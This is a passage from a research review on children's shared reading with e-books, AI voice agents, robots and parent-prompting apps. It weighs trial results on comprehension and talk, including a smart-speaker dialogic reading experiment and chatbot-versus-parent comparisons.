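| Games and unrelated hotspots | −0.21, not significant | Too few studies | Drop |

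The evidence against games is weaker than their reputation suggests, but they also show no benefit, so designers lose nothing by removing them. A sensible compromise is to turn dictionaries off for the first reading and on for later ones, when the child already knows the plot. Researchers haven't tested this, although the children in Korat and Shneor's experiment read each book four times. The conflict between learning words and following the book may be smaller in nonfiction, because the new words are often the subject of the book. E-books improved word learning by 0.42 in studies that included nonfiction and by 0.09 in those with fiction only.

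Nearly all of these gains are on tests of the book's content, not of general language skill. The advantage of e-books for learning words may also be overestimated. When Furenes and colleagues corrected for small studies that probably went unpublished, the estimated effect fell from 0.20 to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant.

### How to tell that a feature distracts

A child's enjoyment is a poor guide to whether she followed the story, since she may love a game that makes her forget it. Parents can have her retell the story afterwards and ask one or two why-questions, such as why Bear had a cold foot. If she describes the frog that burped when she tapped it but can't say what happened to the boot, the frog is distracting her from the story. They can try this on two or three books with the features on and two or three similar ones with them off, because one retelling depends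 heavily on her mood.

The adult's talk is another sign. In Munzer's experiment, parents reading the enhanced e-book talked about the device more than they asked questions or commented on the story. A parent who notices herself saying "wait" or "not that one" on most pages could turn the features off or switch to the paper version. For teachers, the University of Stavanger's *Children's digital books* recommends the VEBB tool, which helps them judge whether a digital book will support classroom dialogue.

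E-book software can log every tap, so designers can see how children use each feature. A feature may be distracting if children often tap it while the narrator is speaking or take a long time to return to the story. To test this, designers can give each child one story with the feature and a comparable one without it, vary the order, and compare comprehension. If each child's two scores correlate at about 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power takes roughly 200 children. Most experiments in this field had fewer than 80, which is one reason their results often disagree.

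## AI reading partners compared with adult readers

Unlike a narrated e-book, a conversational agent can ask a child a question and respond to her answer. To test whether agents work as well as human readers, researchers have assigned some children to hear a story from an agent and others to hear it from an adult. In most of these trials, children understood the story about equally well whether the reader asking them questions was an agent or an adult, but they tended to talk less to the agent. Most of the trials tested children on a single story they had just heard, so the results are much better evidence about story comprehension than about general language skill.

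### A bear story told four ways

*Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele, Vigil and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that best separates the effect of the reader from the effect of the questions. The researchers randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six, at five child-care centres, to four groups. The children heard David Soman's *Three Bears in a Boat* from either a Google Home Mini smart speaker or an adult experimenter, and each kind of reader either read straight through or stopped nine times to ask a question. Every child had a printed copy of the book and turned the pages.

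Six of the questions were easy, with the answer in the text ("What did the bears break?"). The other three asked the child to infer or summarise something ("How did the bears search for the seashell?"). The reader acknowledged the child's answer and then explained the point. For example, after asking why the bears stopped at an island, the reader explained that they hoped to find a blue seashell there because an old bear had described the island to them.

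An earlier paper, *Same benefits, different communication patterns* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), describes how the agent worked. It followed a script, spoke in a woman's recorded voice, and chose its replies by classifying each answer as correct, incorrect, an admission that the child didn't know, or anything else, including silence. The researchers tuned it in three rounds with 20 children. For example, when the agent asked what would happen with the weather, children often replied that it was scary, so the researchers added "scary" to the answers it could recognise.

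After the story, an experimenter tested each child's comprehension with ten questions that differed from those in the dialogue. For most questions, children earned two points for answering unaided and one point if they needed multiple-choice options. They also put four pictures in order and retold part of the plot, and the maximum total score was 23. To measure talk, researchers divided the videos into five-second segments and marked whether the child said anything about the story or anything off-topic in each one.

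| Reader | Children | Average comprehension score (out of 23) | Adjusted score, in standard deviations | Segments with story-related talk | Segments with off-topic talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with questions | 33 | 11.6 | 0.22 | 13% | 1% |
| Adult with questions | 31 | 11.2 | 0.26 | 18% | 2% |
| Adult without questions | 26 | 9.88 | −0.12 | 9% | 4% |
| Agent without questions | 27 | 8.67 | −0.39 | 3% | 1% |

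Children in the adult-with-questions group scored slightly higher than those in the agent-with-questions group after adjustment for age, vocabulary, experience with voice assistants and which experimenter ran the session. The agent group had higher raw scores, but its children were a little older and started with larger vocabularies.

Questions improved comprehension by 0.51 standard deviations across both kinds of reader (95% confidence interval roughly 0.26 to 0.76), or about two points on the test. This effect can't be compared directly with the benchmark of 0.2 to 0.4 for a trained adult, because that benchmark is for general language skill.

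Children did worst with the agent that only narrated. The deficit of 0.27 compared with an adult who only read was not statistically significant, but it is similar to the deficit of plain narrated e-books compared with paper. The agent used a human voice, so an unnatural voice can't explain the difference. Children may have had less reason to speak to the agent, since an adult who asks no questions is still someone to talk to. They made story-related remarks three times as often with the adult as with the agent. Playing audiobooks on a smart speaker is much the same as using this agent.

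A physical body may help a machine hold children's attention. In *Let robots tell stories*, researchers randomly assigned 81 children, aged five and a half on average, to hear stories from a robot called Joey, a tablet or a human instructor. Children paid more attention to the robot than to the tablet or the instructor. The robot group also understood the story better than the tablet group, but this doesn't show that the robot matched the instructor on comprehension.

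### How much of the gain came from talking

Xu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to study why questions helped. This method estimates how much of a difference between two groups is explained by an intermediate step, in this case story-related talk.

Children whose agent only narrated produced 1.12 standard deviations less story-related talk than those whose agent asked questions. Across the four groups, a child who talked one standard deviation more about the story scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on comprehension, after allowing for group, off-topic talk, age, vocabulary and experience with voice assistants. Multiplying the two gives the part of the gap that passes through talk:

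1.12 × 0.18 ≈ 0.20

Talk accounts for 0.20 of the total gap of 0.54, or a little over a third. Much of the remaining 0.34 could come from the agent's replies, which repeated and explained parts of the plot, so even a child who said nothing would have heard why the bears stopped at the island.

The estimate of 0.20 is uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned the questions but not how much each child talked. Children who follow the plot have more to say about it, so good comprehension may cause some of the talk. The researchers also chose the two kinds of talk for this analysis because they correlated with comprehension in the same data, which they acknowledge takes advantage of chance patterns.

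The analysis helps explain why children talked more with the adult but didn't understand the story noticeably better. When both readers asked questions, the adult's group produced 0.55 standard deviations more story-related talk than the agent's. At 0.18 per standard deviation, that corresponds to a comprehension difference of only 0.10, far too small to detect in an experiment of this size. The adult's group also talked more off topic, which was associated with lower scores and partly offset this difference. But talk may matter more for general language skill, which grows over months of conversation, than for answering questions about one story.

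### Whether the replies need to fit the answer

The questions in the bear experiment always came with replies, so the experiment can't show whether the replies had to respond to what the child said. Some of the same researchers tested this directly in a television experiment. For *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues worked with the US children's broadcaster PBS KIDS on episodes of the science cartoon *Elinor Wonders Why*. Some children watched the ordinary broadcast. Others watched a version in which Elinor asked questions, waited for a fixed time and gave every child the same general reply. In a third version, Elinor asked the same questions, but software recognised each child's answer and responded to it.

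Children with the responsive Elinor did better on a science test than both other groups, and gave longer or better answers than children who heard general replies. Although the experiment concerned science and video, it is the clearest evidence here that software can respond usefully to what a child says. It also suggests that questions followed by a generic "Great job!" provide only part of the benefit.

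The timing of a reply seems to matter even when its content doesn't change. In *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*, Mickey asks viewers questions and praises them after ten seconds, whatever they say. Xu, He and colleagues describe an experiment by Carter and colleagues in which children answered 35% of his questions with this fixed delay, and 73% when a hidden experimenter triggered the praise as soon as a child finished speaking.

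A parent can check in a few minutes whether an AI reading partner's replies depend on the answers it gets and how quickly they come. She can answer one question correctly, answer another wrongly and leave a third unanswered.

### How close to equal the agent and the adult were

Xu and colleagues concluded that the agent could replicate the benefits of dialogic reading with a human partner. The adjusted scores of the two groups that heard questions were very close (p = 0.78), but a non-significant difference doesn't show that two things are equal. A confidence interval is more informative, and it can be calculated from the adjusted scores and their standard errors, which were 0.14 for both groups:

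- Difference (agent minus adult): 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04
- Standard error of the difference: √(0.14² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.20
- 95% interval: −0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.20, or about −0.43 to 0.35

On the test, that range runs from about two points worse than the adult to one and a half points better. At the bottom, the agent's deficit would be larger than the 0.38 that children gained when the adult asked questions instead of just reading. At the top, the agent would be better than the adult by nearly as much. The data are compatible with either extreme, although a small difference is more likely.

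This interval is rough because it treats the two averages as independent, though both come from the same regression. Based on the reported p-value, the exact interval is probably somewhat narrower, but it would still include a deficit of about 0.3. Anyone could calculate it from the children's data, which are public in Xu and Warschauer's *Conversational agents for dialogic reading* (2021). A trial to rule out a deficit of 0.2 would need far more than the 64 children in these two groups.

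Even a very large trial of this design would compare the agent with an adult reading in an unusual way. The experimenter asked the agent's nine questions and gave its scripted replies. If a child asked something or started a conversation, the experimenter answered briefly or said "okay" and carried on. This sensibly kept the words the same in both groups, but it removed much of what a parent does well. The experimenter could not ask why a bird would want the lost boot, as the father reading about it could. Many parents ask few questions, though, and an agent that reliably asks nine good ones might do better than they would. Xu and colleagues recommend testing agents against familiar adults, both skilled and unskilled readers, reading as they normally do.

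The children also had a median score of 115 on a vocabulary test, which is at the 83rd percentile and well above the national average of 100. About three-quarters scored 103 or higher. The children came from middle-class communities, and more than two in five used voice assistants at least monthly.

The agent was also probably better prepared than most products. The researchers had tuned it to nine questions about one book, and it had to handle only a 15-minute session. Xu and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 voice apps, which found that many of those claiming to help children learn language had no basis in research. An app on sale may therefore not match the one in this experiment. But the researchers collected their data in 2019, and language models can now handle a much wider range of answers than their script could, so a current agent could be better at conversation.

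### What children said to each reader

The 2021 paper reports results for 90 children in three groups, whose reading partner was an agent that asked questions, an adult who asked questions or an adult who only read. These are almost certainly the same children as in three of the four groups in the 2022 paper, because the group sizes (33, 31 and 26), average vocabulary scores, book and questions all match. The 2021 paper should therefore not count as a second trial.

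The paper is still a useful check on the first result because it scored the picture-ordering task differently and adjusted for slightly different factors. In this analysis, the agent's group did worse than the adult's by 0.20 (p = 0.29), compared with 0.04 in the first result. The p-value implies an interval from about −0.57 to 0.17. If modest changes in the analysis can move the estimate by 0.16, the near-perfect tie in the later paper deserves little weight, and "Same benefits" in that paper's title is too strong.

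The main contribution of the 2021 paper is a closer look at the children's answers to the nine questions.

| Children's answers | To the adult | To the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer, easy questions | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Words per answer, harder questions | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Different words per answer, harder questions | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Relevance, on a scale of 0 to 2 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| Correct answers | 52% | 51% |
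| Clarity of speech, on a scale of 0 to 2 | 1.87 | 1.93 |

Children gave equally short answers to the AI and the adult when questions were easy, but on harder questions they said about a third more to the adult and used more varied words. Harder questions give children the most practice in building sentences, so this is a disadvantage for the AI, even though children answered as many questions correctly with it as with the adult.

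Children gave longer answers to the adult than to the AI agent. Both readers followed the same script, so the difference can't have come from better questions. Something else about the adult must have encouraged longer answers, perhaps that she looked at the child while waiting. An agent in a speaker can't do that, but it could ask for more, and Xu and colleagues suggest prompts such as "Can you say some more?" Children spoke slightly more clearly to the agent, possibly because they expected it to have trouble understanding them.

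Older children also say less to a machine than to a person. In an undergraduate thesis at the University of Michigan, *How Children Learn with Artificial Intelligence*, Hurtado (2024) compared a human partner with an AI voice agent for 60 children aged 7 to 13. The children listened to *Henry Huggins*, a chapter book, and answered 12 questions during the story, half about what characters were thinking and half about physical facts.

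Children spoke an average of 69 words in total to the human and 53 to the agent in response to questions about thoughts. They answered 88% of these questions correctly with the human and 67% with the agent, compared with 93% and 81% of factual questions. The agent used a recording of a human voice, so a robotic tone can't explain these differences.

The two groups did not differ significantly overall on the test after the story, but every group averaged above 90%, so the test was too easy to reveal much. The children in Hurtado's study also gave the agent fewer correct answers during the story, whereas the preschoolers in the bear experiment were equally accurate with both readers. The children's ages or the kind of questions might explain the difference, but 60 children are too few to settle it.

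### Children who start with weaker language

An agent is most appealing for families in which nobody has the time or confidence to talk about books, and children in those families may need the most help with language. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot with 148 children, averaging five years and ten months old, from less well-off families in Beijing. As in Xu's experiment, the four groups had either a chatbot or a human partner, with or without dialogic techniques.

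Overall, the chatbot's dialogue improved story comprehension and word learning, and its support was comparable to the human's. How much it helped comprehension depended on the child's language skill, and children with stronger language benefited. Age and reading ability did not have the same influence.

This result is more worrying for designers than an average effect of zero would be among children who already speak well. To benefit from a question, a child has to understand it, put an answer into words and say it clearly enough for the software to recognise. A human can rephrase the question or guess what a mumbled answer means. The chatbot may have done this less well, though the experiment doesn't identify the cause. Mol and colleagues found a similar weakness in human dialogic reading, with much smaller gains among children at risk of language problems.

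Xu and colleagues found no sign that the benefit depended on vocabulary, but few of the children they studied had below-average vocabularies, so their experiment could easily have missed such an effect. The Beijing result is therefore the better guide for a nursery that wants to use an agent with children who are behind. However, that study had only about 37 children in each group, and its result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that agents don't help such children.

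Several of the same researchers later found a different pattern among older children. In Zhou, Wang and colleagues' *Chatbot versus preservice teacher-led reading in primary schools* (2026), 127 primary pupils in China read plain text with a chatbot, with a trainee teacher or alone. Both the chatbot and the trainee read aloud, asked questions and gave feedback. The chatbot improved overall comprehension about as much as the trainee did, and led to higher scores on inference questions. It was particularly effective for pupils who began with weaker reading skills and less motivation.

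These findings conflict less than they seem to because the children's difficulties differ. A seven-year-old who reads poorly may understand speech well, and if a chatbot reads aloud, she doesn't have to do the part she finds hard. A five-year-old with weak spoken language still has to use that language to talk to the chatbot.

### A language model against parents

Both the agents and the adults in Xu's experiment followed a script. In *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 67 children aged five to eight, who were learning English as a foreign language, to use an e-book with either a language-model agent or their own parent. The agent spoke both English and the child's first language, asked questions about the story and offered help based on the answers.

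Children who read with the agent understood the story better than those who read with a parent, on both immediate and delayed tests. The two groups did about equally well on vocabulary and retelling the story. Children with the agent also looked at the book more and were more engaged in what they did, while those with a parent showed more emotion and talked more about the story.

The comprehension result depends heavily on what the parents did. According to Schooling Frontier's *A study of 67 children shows the answer*, a summary of the trial, the parents used the same e-book without the agent and led the conversation themselves, but they were not trained in dialogic reading. They often focused on teaching English, asking what something was called or telling the child to repeat a word. They asked relatively few questions about the plot, whereas the agent was built to ask about it.

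The trial therefore compared dialogic reading by software with ordinary reading by parents, some of whom may have lacked confidence in English, so it doesn't show that the agent was a better dialogic reader than a parent could be. A third group, in which parents learned to ask "Why did he do that?" in whichever language they preferred, might have closed the gap at little cost. The comparison is still realistic for many families, because a parent deciding whether to buy such an e-book is usually untrained too and may well treat an English story as a vocabulary lesson.

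The trial also casts some doubt on the idea that talk explains the gains in comprehension. In the bear experiment, children who talked more about the story tended to understand it better, but in this trial the group that talked more understood the story less well. This may be because naming a picture in English counts as story-related talk but doesn't make a child think about the plot. If so, designers should care more about what a question makes the child work out than about how many words she says.

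The vocabulary and retelling results are uncertain. With about 33 children in each group, a difference would have to be nearly half a standard deviation to be statistically significant in a simple comparison, so the study could easily miss a moderate advantage for either side. Some children also had trouble with speech recognition and slow loading, according to Schooling Frontier. The agent did better on comprehension despite these faults, so a more reliable version might do better still.

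The greater warmth of reading with parents doesn't seem to have helped children on these tests, but the tests didn't measure how keen the children were to read again.

Some comparisons favour parents over the agent. Education Week (2025) describes two studies of Chinese kindergartners. Children who read with AI chatbots improved in language development, vocabulary and syntax, but those who read with a parent did better on listening comprehension. If these parents were reading in their own language, they would not have had the difficulty faced by the parents in Xiao and colleagues' study. The two sets of findings would then be compatible, and would suggest that an agent is most useful in a language the parent doesn't speak well.

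### Several weeks of reading

A single session can't show what happens once the novelty wears off, or whether small gains add up. Zeng, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *We are stronger together*, ran one of the few trials that can help answer these questions. They randomly assigned 203 Chinese kindergartners, aged just over five on average, to four groups. For four weeks, the children read specially written mathematical storybooks, each twice a week. A parent led dialogic reading in one group, a robot led it in another, and a parent and a robot did it together in a third. In the fourth, an active control, parents read the same kind of book without dialogic prompts.

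The study measured children's numeracy and their mathematical language, meaning the words they use to talk about quantities and comparisons. Both improved the most with a parent and robot together, and the gains lasted until the delayed test. The robot alone improved mathematical language by less and did not improve numeracy.

This study is good evidence that learning from a robot can last beyond the day of the reading. It is weaker evidence about whether a robot can replace a parent, because the robot did best when a parent was there. In that group, a research assistant secretly operated the robot, and software might make a worse partner. Mathematical language is also much narrower than general language skill, and a storybook designed to teach it gives children direct practice.

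*AI vs. Parent* (2026), a conference poster, describes a smaller study that followed children at home for longer. It covered 150 learning sessions over six weeks with ten children aged about three and a half to seven and a half. Each child learned with both a language-model agent and a parent. The agent and the parents delivered the structured literacy lessons equally faithfully. Younger children learned more with their parents, while older ones did as well or better with the agent.

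Ten children are too few to establish where the change happens, and one or two unusual families could produce the whole pattern. An age difference is plausible, though, because a three-year-old is harder to understand and more likely to need an adult to keep her on task. In the bear experiment, older children also seemed to gain more from questions. That difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07) and didn't depend on whether the adult or the agent asked them. A parent of a three-year-old therefore has more reason to be cautious about handing the story over to a speaker than a parent of a six-year-old, even if both children seem happy to talk to it.

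## Devices that help the parent read

Most trials of AI reading partners put the agent in the adult's place. A device can instead help the adult talk with the child about the book. If an e-book suggests a question about a lost boot in the story, the device doesn't need to understand the child's answer, because the parent hears it. This avoids one of the hardest problems for conversational agents, recognizing a three-year-old's speech. But the device helps only if the parent uses its suggestions. Most researchers have therefore measured how much parents and children talk, and fewer have tested what the children learn.

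### A character who asks the first question

*An Enhanced eBook Facilitates Parent-Child Talk During Shared Reading* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 32 low-income American families. Each parent and child, aged three to five, went through *The Big Dog Problem*, a narrated e-book on an iPad, twice in one session. Half of the pairs, chosen at random, used a version with an extra character, a teenager called Ramone. On the title page, he spent half a minute encouraging parents to talk about the story, without teaching any technique. When the narration of a page ended, he appeared in the corner and asked a question.

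In the first reading, Ramone's questions were mostly easy, such as who was taller, Peg or Cat. In the second, he asked harder ones, such as why the two wanted to be taller than the dog or what the child does when she can't reach something. He didn't appear on five of the 12 pages in the second reading, where parents could tap a picture of a coffee cup for a hint. Because Ramone couldn't hear the child, he could demonstrate the prompt in the PEER sequence but not the evaluation or the expansion, which parents had to supply.

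| Average for each pair | With Ramone | Without Ramone |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per reading | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| Parent's words per reading | 448 | 109 |
| Parent's words, leaving out those Ramone used | 284 | 79 |
| Child's words per reading | 127 | 26 |
| Parent's own questions on the five pages without his prompts | 9.9 | 0.7 |
| Conversational turns per page on those five pages | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Story words the child recognised afterwards, out of 6 | 4.25 | 4.36 |
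| Comprehension questions the child got right, out of 5 | 2.40 | 2.35 |

Parents and children also said significantly more per minute with Ramone, so the longer sessions don't explain all of the extra talk. On the five pages, 10 of the 16 parents never tapped the coffee cup, and 12 asked their own questions on at least three. They seem to have picked up the habit within half an hour, though a single session can't show whether they kept it.

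The comparison parents said very little, about 109 words in more than four minutes, because the narrator did the reading while most of them listened and turned the page. The experiment shows what prompts add to a narrated e-book, not to a paper book. It is unclear how much narration itself reduces parents' talk. Strouse, Troseth and Stuckelman (2023), in *Page and screen*, found no evidence that a digital format or automatic narration reduced conversation compared with print, at least when the digital book was carefully designed. In Munzer's study, toddlers and parents talked less about the story with commercial e-books, so the answer may depend on the book and the child's age.

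The extra talk made no difference to the children's scores. Troseth and colleagues point out that two readings are probably too few, because children in dialogic reading studies usually need weeks with a story to learn its vocabulary. The groups were also so small that only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation would have been statistically significant. In an earlier experiment they describe, a teacher on screen asked three-year-olds questions during video storybooks over four weeks. These children learned nearly as many words as children whose parents had trained in dialogic questioning, but only the children with trained parents did significantly better than the control group.

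### Fifteen experiments on talk

*Features of digital media which influence social interactions between adults and children* (Mathers, Kolancali and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 experiments with 627 parent-child pairs. In each, the researchers varied a feature of an app or e-book and observed how a parent and child used it together. Some added prompts or a dictionary, and others removed distracting games or the narration. The average effect on interaction was 0.56, but it varied greatly between experiments.

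| Outcome | Comparisons | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interaction between parent and child | 16 | 0.56 | 0.01 to 1.10 |
| Parent's side of it | 13 | 0.74 | 0.05 to 1.42 |
| Child's side of it | 9 | 0.20 | −0.32 to 0.71 |
| All interaction, e-books with conversation prompts | 4 | 0.84 | 0.52 to 1.16 |
| Language used, e-books with conversation prompts | 4 | 0.99 | 0.56 to 1.42 |
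| Later outcomes, mostly children's language | 8 | 0.30 | −0.29 to 0.88 |

Conversation prompts have the best support of any feature, with effects of 0.84 and 0.99. Both figures come from the same four comparisons, three of which used the e-book with Ramone. The reviewers rated the fourth as low in quality. The evidence is therefore strong that one well-made book gets parents talking, but much weaker that prompts do so in general. Researchers found no effect when they put suggestions for parents in a creative play app instead of an e-book. Parents may expect to talk over a book but not over a game.

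The parents also gained much more than the children, whose gains were not statistically significant. Mathers and colleagues warn that nobody has yet established whether gains in talk lead to gains for the child. The average effect on later outcomes was 0.30, with an interval that includes zero, and they suspect publication bias in that set of results.

The main doubt about this approach is that a parent's behaviour can change a lot while the child's language changes little. In the trials that Dowdall and colleagues pooled, caregivers' skill improved far more than children's language, and in the 2020 trial by Noble and colleagues the children gained nothing measurable. An effect of 0.99 on talk is therefore not comparable with the benchmark of 0.2 to 0.4 for general language skill. If prompts worked as well as weeks of training, we might expect the child to gain something in that range, but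 the Noble trial is a reason to expect less.

Commercially developed media had almost no effect on interaction (0.10), compared with 0.63 for commercial products that researchers had modified and 1.40 for media that researchers built. This difference gives buyers little evidence of how well companies can write prompts, because all six commercial comparisons tested other features, such as hotspots, narration and ways of moving shapes on a screen.

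Prompts can also accompany a printed book. Leech, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability of a Conversational Agent to Enhance Parent-Child Shared Reading*, gave 20 parents of three- to five-year-olds an app that first explained interactive reading. While they read, a conversational agent spoke prompts encouraging talk beyond what was on the page. Parents and children talked nearly twice as much as when they read without the agent, and they still talked a lot when using it about a month later, when some of the novelty had presumably worn off. Parents mostly expanded on the agent's prompts rather than repeating them. This was a small usability test, but the design is attractive because the child keeps looking at a paper book.

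### A book in a language the parent doesn't speak well

Parents can know how to talk about a story and still struggle when it is in a foreign language. In the trial that compared parents with a language-model agent, many parents treated an English e-book as a vocabulary lesson and asked little about the plot. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *The role of bilingual discussion prompts in shared E-book reading*, tested an English e-book that supplies questions about the plot. They randomly assigned 107 pairs of Chinese-speaking parents and children aged three to seven to read the e-book with the questions (64 pairs) or without them (43 pairs). Each pair read it at home once a day for two consecutive days.

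The hero, a butterfly called Little Oak, asked ten questions in each reading, with harder ones on the second day. A voice read each question in English while the text appeared in English and Chinese, so a parent with little English could ask it in Chinese. The child answered about half of the questions by tapping one of several pictures. Little Oak then explained why a correct answer was right, or told the child to try again after a wrong one. For the other questions, such as whether the child had ever seen a snake, he gave his own answer as an example after the child replied.

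Children who read with the questions scored 19.4 out of 24 on story comprehension, against 14.6 for the others (d = 1.07). They also retold the story better, scoring 15.1 against 11.7 (d = 0.66). Both groups recognised about 14 of 25 English words from the story, and the difference in naming them was not significant. This fits the pattern in other experiments, because Little Oak's questions were about the plot. The paper describes the two groups' vocabulary gains as comparable, but the researchers tested vocabulary only after the readings, so the scores could partly reflect words the children already knew.

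An effect of 1.07 is about twice what Xu and colleagues found when an agent or adult asked questions about the bear story. Children hearing a story in a foreign language may have more to gain from a pause to check what is going on, especially if their parents use it to translate. The researchers filmed the sessions and analysed 20 of them. Parents translated something at 75% of the questions and asked a follow-up question of their own at 58%. One mother translated the question about snakes, then asked whether the child had seen one at the zoo, whether he liked them and why not. (They bite.)

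The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from conversations like that one. Little Oak's feedback also explained the plot, so a child alone with the e-book might have learned some of the same things. Separating the two effects would require another group of children who used the questions without a parent. Not every family used the questions as intended. Children said nothing at about one question in ten, some pairs skipped questions, and several parents answered for their child. A few children complained that the questions interrupted the story, though 82% liked them.

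### Robots with and without a teacher

Research on robots in education seems to offer the clearest case for keeping an adult involved. In *Social robots*, de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026) pooled 78 studies that compared learning with a physical robot to learning in some other way. Groups that learned from a robot with a teacher present did much better than groups with only a teacher (d = 0.88, 18 comparisons), while groups with only a robot did about as well as groups with only a teacher (d = −0.06, 27 comparisons).

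de Winter and colleagues describe the second kind of robot as replacing the teacher, but "replaced" has a narrow meaning here. It means only that no human tutor took part in the robot group's training, which might be a short session on a few words. It does not mean that a school removed a teacher. They also conclude that such robots are ineffective, which is misleading. A score of −0.06 against a human teacher means that students learned about as much from the robot as from the person. If we treat the 27 comparisons as independent and equally important, the 95% interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.10. Students who learned with robots also did much better than those who had no training at all (0.75).

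The effect of 0.88 comes from adding a robot to a teacher, and the effect of −0.06 comes from replacing a teacher with a robot. The gap between them doesn't prove that robots and teachers work better as a team. If a robot were exactly as useful as a teacher, replacing the teacher would have no effect and adding the robot would produce a gain, even if working together had no extra benefit. To test for that benefit, researchers would need to compare a teacher and a robot with a teacher and some other help, such as a human assistant or a tablet.

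Other differences between the studies could also widen the gap. The review included studies that did not randomise individual students, and keen teachers who volunteer for a robot project may teach better anyway. It weighted all studies equally, so a few small ones with effects near 2 could raise the average. Effects were larger outside Europe (0.53) than in Europe (0.17), and papers that described robots more positively, as rated by a language model, tended to report larger effects. The review doesn't report whether the co-teaching advantage holds within each region.

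Little of this applies directly to bedtime stories. The studies covered subjects from vocabulary to mathematics and learners of many ages. In a classroom, a robot can run a drill while the teacher helps pupils who are stuck, but this advantage doesn't apply to a parent with one child. The closest evidence for families is the trial by Zeng and colleagues, in which children gained most when a parent and a robot read with them together. But a hidden research assistant operated the robot, so the result may be hard to reproduce with a product.

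### Letting the parent choose how much to do

Parents want different kinds of help at different times. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten families for *StoryBuddy* and found that parents valued stories as time together, but also wanted something to occupy the child when they were busy, for example in a work meeting. StoryBuddy has a mode for each situation. In the co-reading mode, the software suggests questions generated from the story's text, along with follow-up questions, and the parent decides what to ask. In the automatic mode, the parent chooses the types of question in advance, picks from the generated ones and edits the follow-ups. A chatbot then reads the story, asks the questions and responds to the child without the parent.

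In the automatic mode, the parent still has work to do, but she can do it earlier in the day. She also screens out poor questions when she chooses which ones to use. Zhang and colleagues note that question generators often produce questions that are factually correct but trivial, or that contain words too hard for a child. They trained theirs on storybooks annotated by education experts and still left the selection to parents. They tested the system's usability with 12 parent-child pairs, far too few to show an effect on language.

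Vargas-Diaz, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe TaleMate, which lets a family assign each character in a book to the parent, the child or one of six synthetic voices. The parent presses a button to start each line, so she can stop and talk whenever she likes. A child who can't read yet can repeat her character's lines after the parent. This could help a parent who finds it tiring to read every voice herself, but it doesn't help one who doesn't know what questions to ask. The researchers were still running their first user tests when they described the system.

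*Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children* (2025) describes StoryMate, a newer chatbot that uses a language model and helps the child decide whether to have questions during the story and how often. Parents can see a record of the reading on a dashboard. Children may enjoy the control, but a child who finds questions difficult could turn them off, even though they are the part most likely to help her.

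Flexible tools have a similar weakness for adults. The automatic mode is easier on a tiring evening, so a family that bought StoryBuddy to read together could gradually come to use it in place of the parent. A short usability test can't detect this, but a developer could by logging which mode each family uses over several months. A parent could also notice whether she still sits down for the story.

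### When a model writes the story

Some apps also generate the book that the parent and child share. In Let's Story, part of the Applaydu app, a child chooses a plot, setting, character and theme, and the app narrates an AI-generated story that combines them. The games company Gameloft and the confectionery maker Ferrero developed Let's Story with researchers at the University of Oxford. The Oxford team's paper, *Did a robot write that?* (Ratner, Ong and colleagues, 2025), describes how families reacted to it before its launch in September 2024. The abstract reports 22 parent-child pairs, but the methods section lists 22 people, which makes 11 pairs.

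Five French-speaking families in Paris tried it first. They liked the mixture of play and reading, but parents found the stories too long and dense, and the French sounded like a translation. Pictures often didn't match the text, and families found the narrator's voice flat. The developers then revised the stories and pictures, and added discussion questions for parents at the beginning, middle and end. Six English-speaking families in the UK and the US tested the new version online.

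Parents in the second group welcomed the questions and said they helped the conversation. They also said the stories lacked humour and drama, and several children couldn't say what had happened in their story. British families disliked the narrator's American accent, while American families thought the same narrator sounded too British. The two groups differed in language, country and the version they used, so their comments can't show how much the questions helped. The researchers did not measure learning. They recommend such stories as a supplement to books by human authors.

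Text, images and synthetic voices have improved a great deal since those tests in January and June 2024, and some of these faults may be gone. A muddled plot is the most serious of them, because a child who can't follow a story has little to say about it, however good the questions are. Parents can check this by asking her to retell it. The app had 2.4 million story sessions in its first six months, so its makers had the means to run a much larger test. (Ferrero also funded the meta-analysis by Mathers and colleagues, who state that it had no part in the research. Two of the Oxford researchers worked on both papers.)

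### Which families these tools suit

Prompting tools are most useful to parents who are willing to talk about a book but aren't sure how. Training can help them, but the trials that trained caregivers for an hour or less showed no reliable benefit, and parents with the least spare time are the least likely to attend longer training. An e-book can show them a prompt on the page where they need it. Mathers and colleagues report that parents who had used the e-book with Ramone also interacted better with their children when reading new books without prompts, so a family might not need the tool for long. E-book dictionaries similarly led mothers to explain more words.

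Keeping the parent involved also helps because parents can do things that are hard for software. They can usually understand a mumbled answer, and they remember events from the child's life, such as leaving a glove on the bus. Preschoolers also say more to an adult than to an agent when questions are hard. These advantages matter most with toddlers and younger preschoolers, whose speech is the hardest for software to recognize.

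The drawback of these tools is that an adult has to be present and do more. Families with Ramone took almost twice as long over each reading. Many parents skip reading because they are tired, and an e-book that turns a four-minute story into an eight-minute conversation won't help them much. If no adult can sit down with the child, suggestions for a parent are useless, and the choice is between an agent, a recording and no story.

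The comparison parents in Troseth's experiment asked almost no questions, so a parent who already asks plenty will gain less from such a tool than they would have. The best evidence that children learn more comes from the Chinese families reading in English, and even there the gain was in understanding one story. A parent reading in a second language therefore has a better reason to buy such a tool than a talkative parent reading in her first language.

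## How to build a reading dialogue with a language model

When no adult can read with the child, an agent has to do what the father did on the bear page. It must choose a moment to ask a question, wait, understand the answer, reply and return to the story. A language model is good at producing the words. In systems tested with children, the breakdowns came mostly from the steps around the model, such as ending a child's turn too early or transcribing her answer wrongly.

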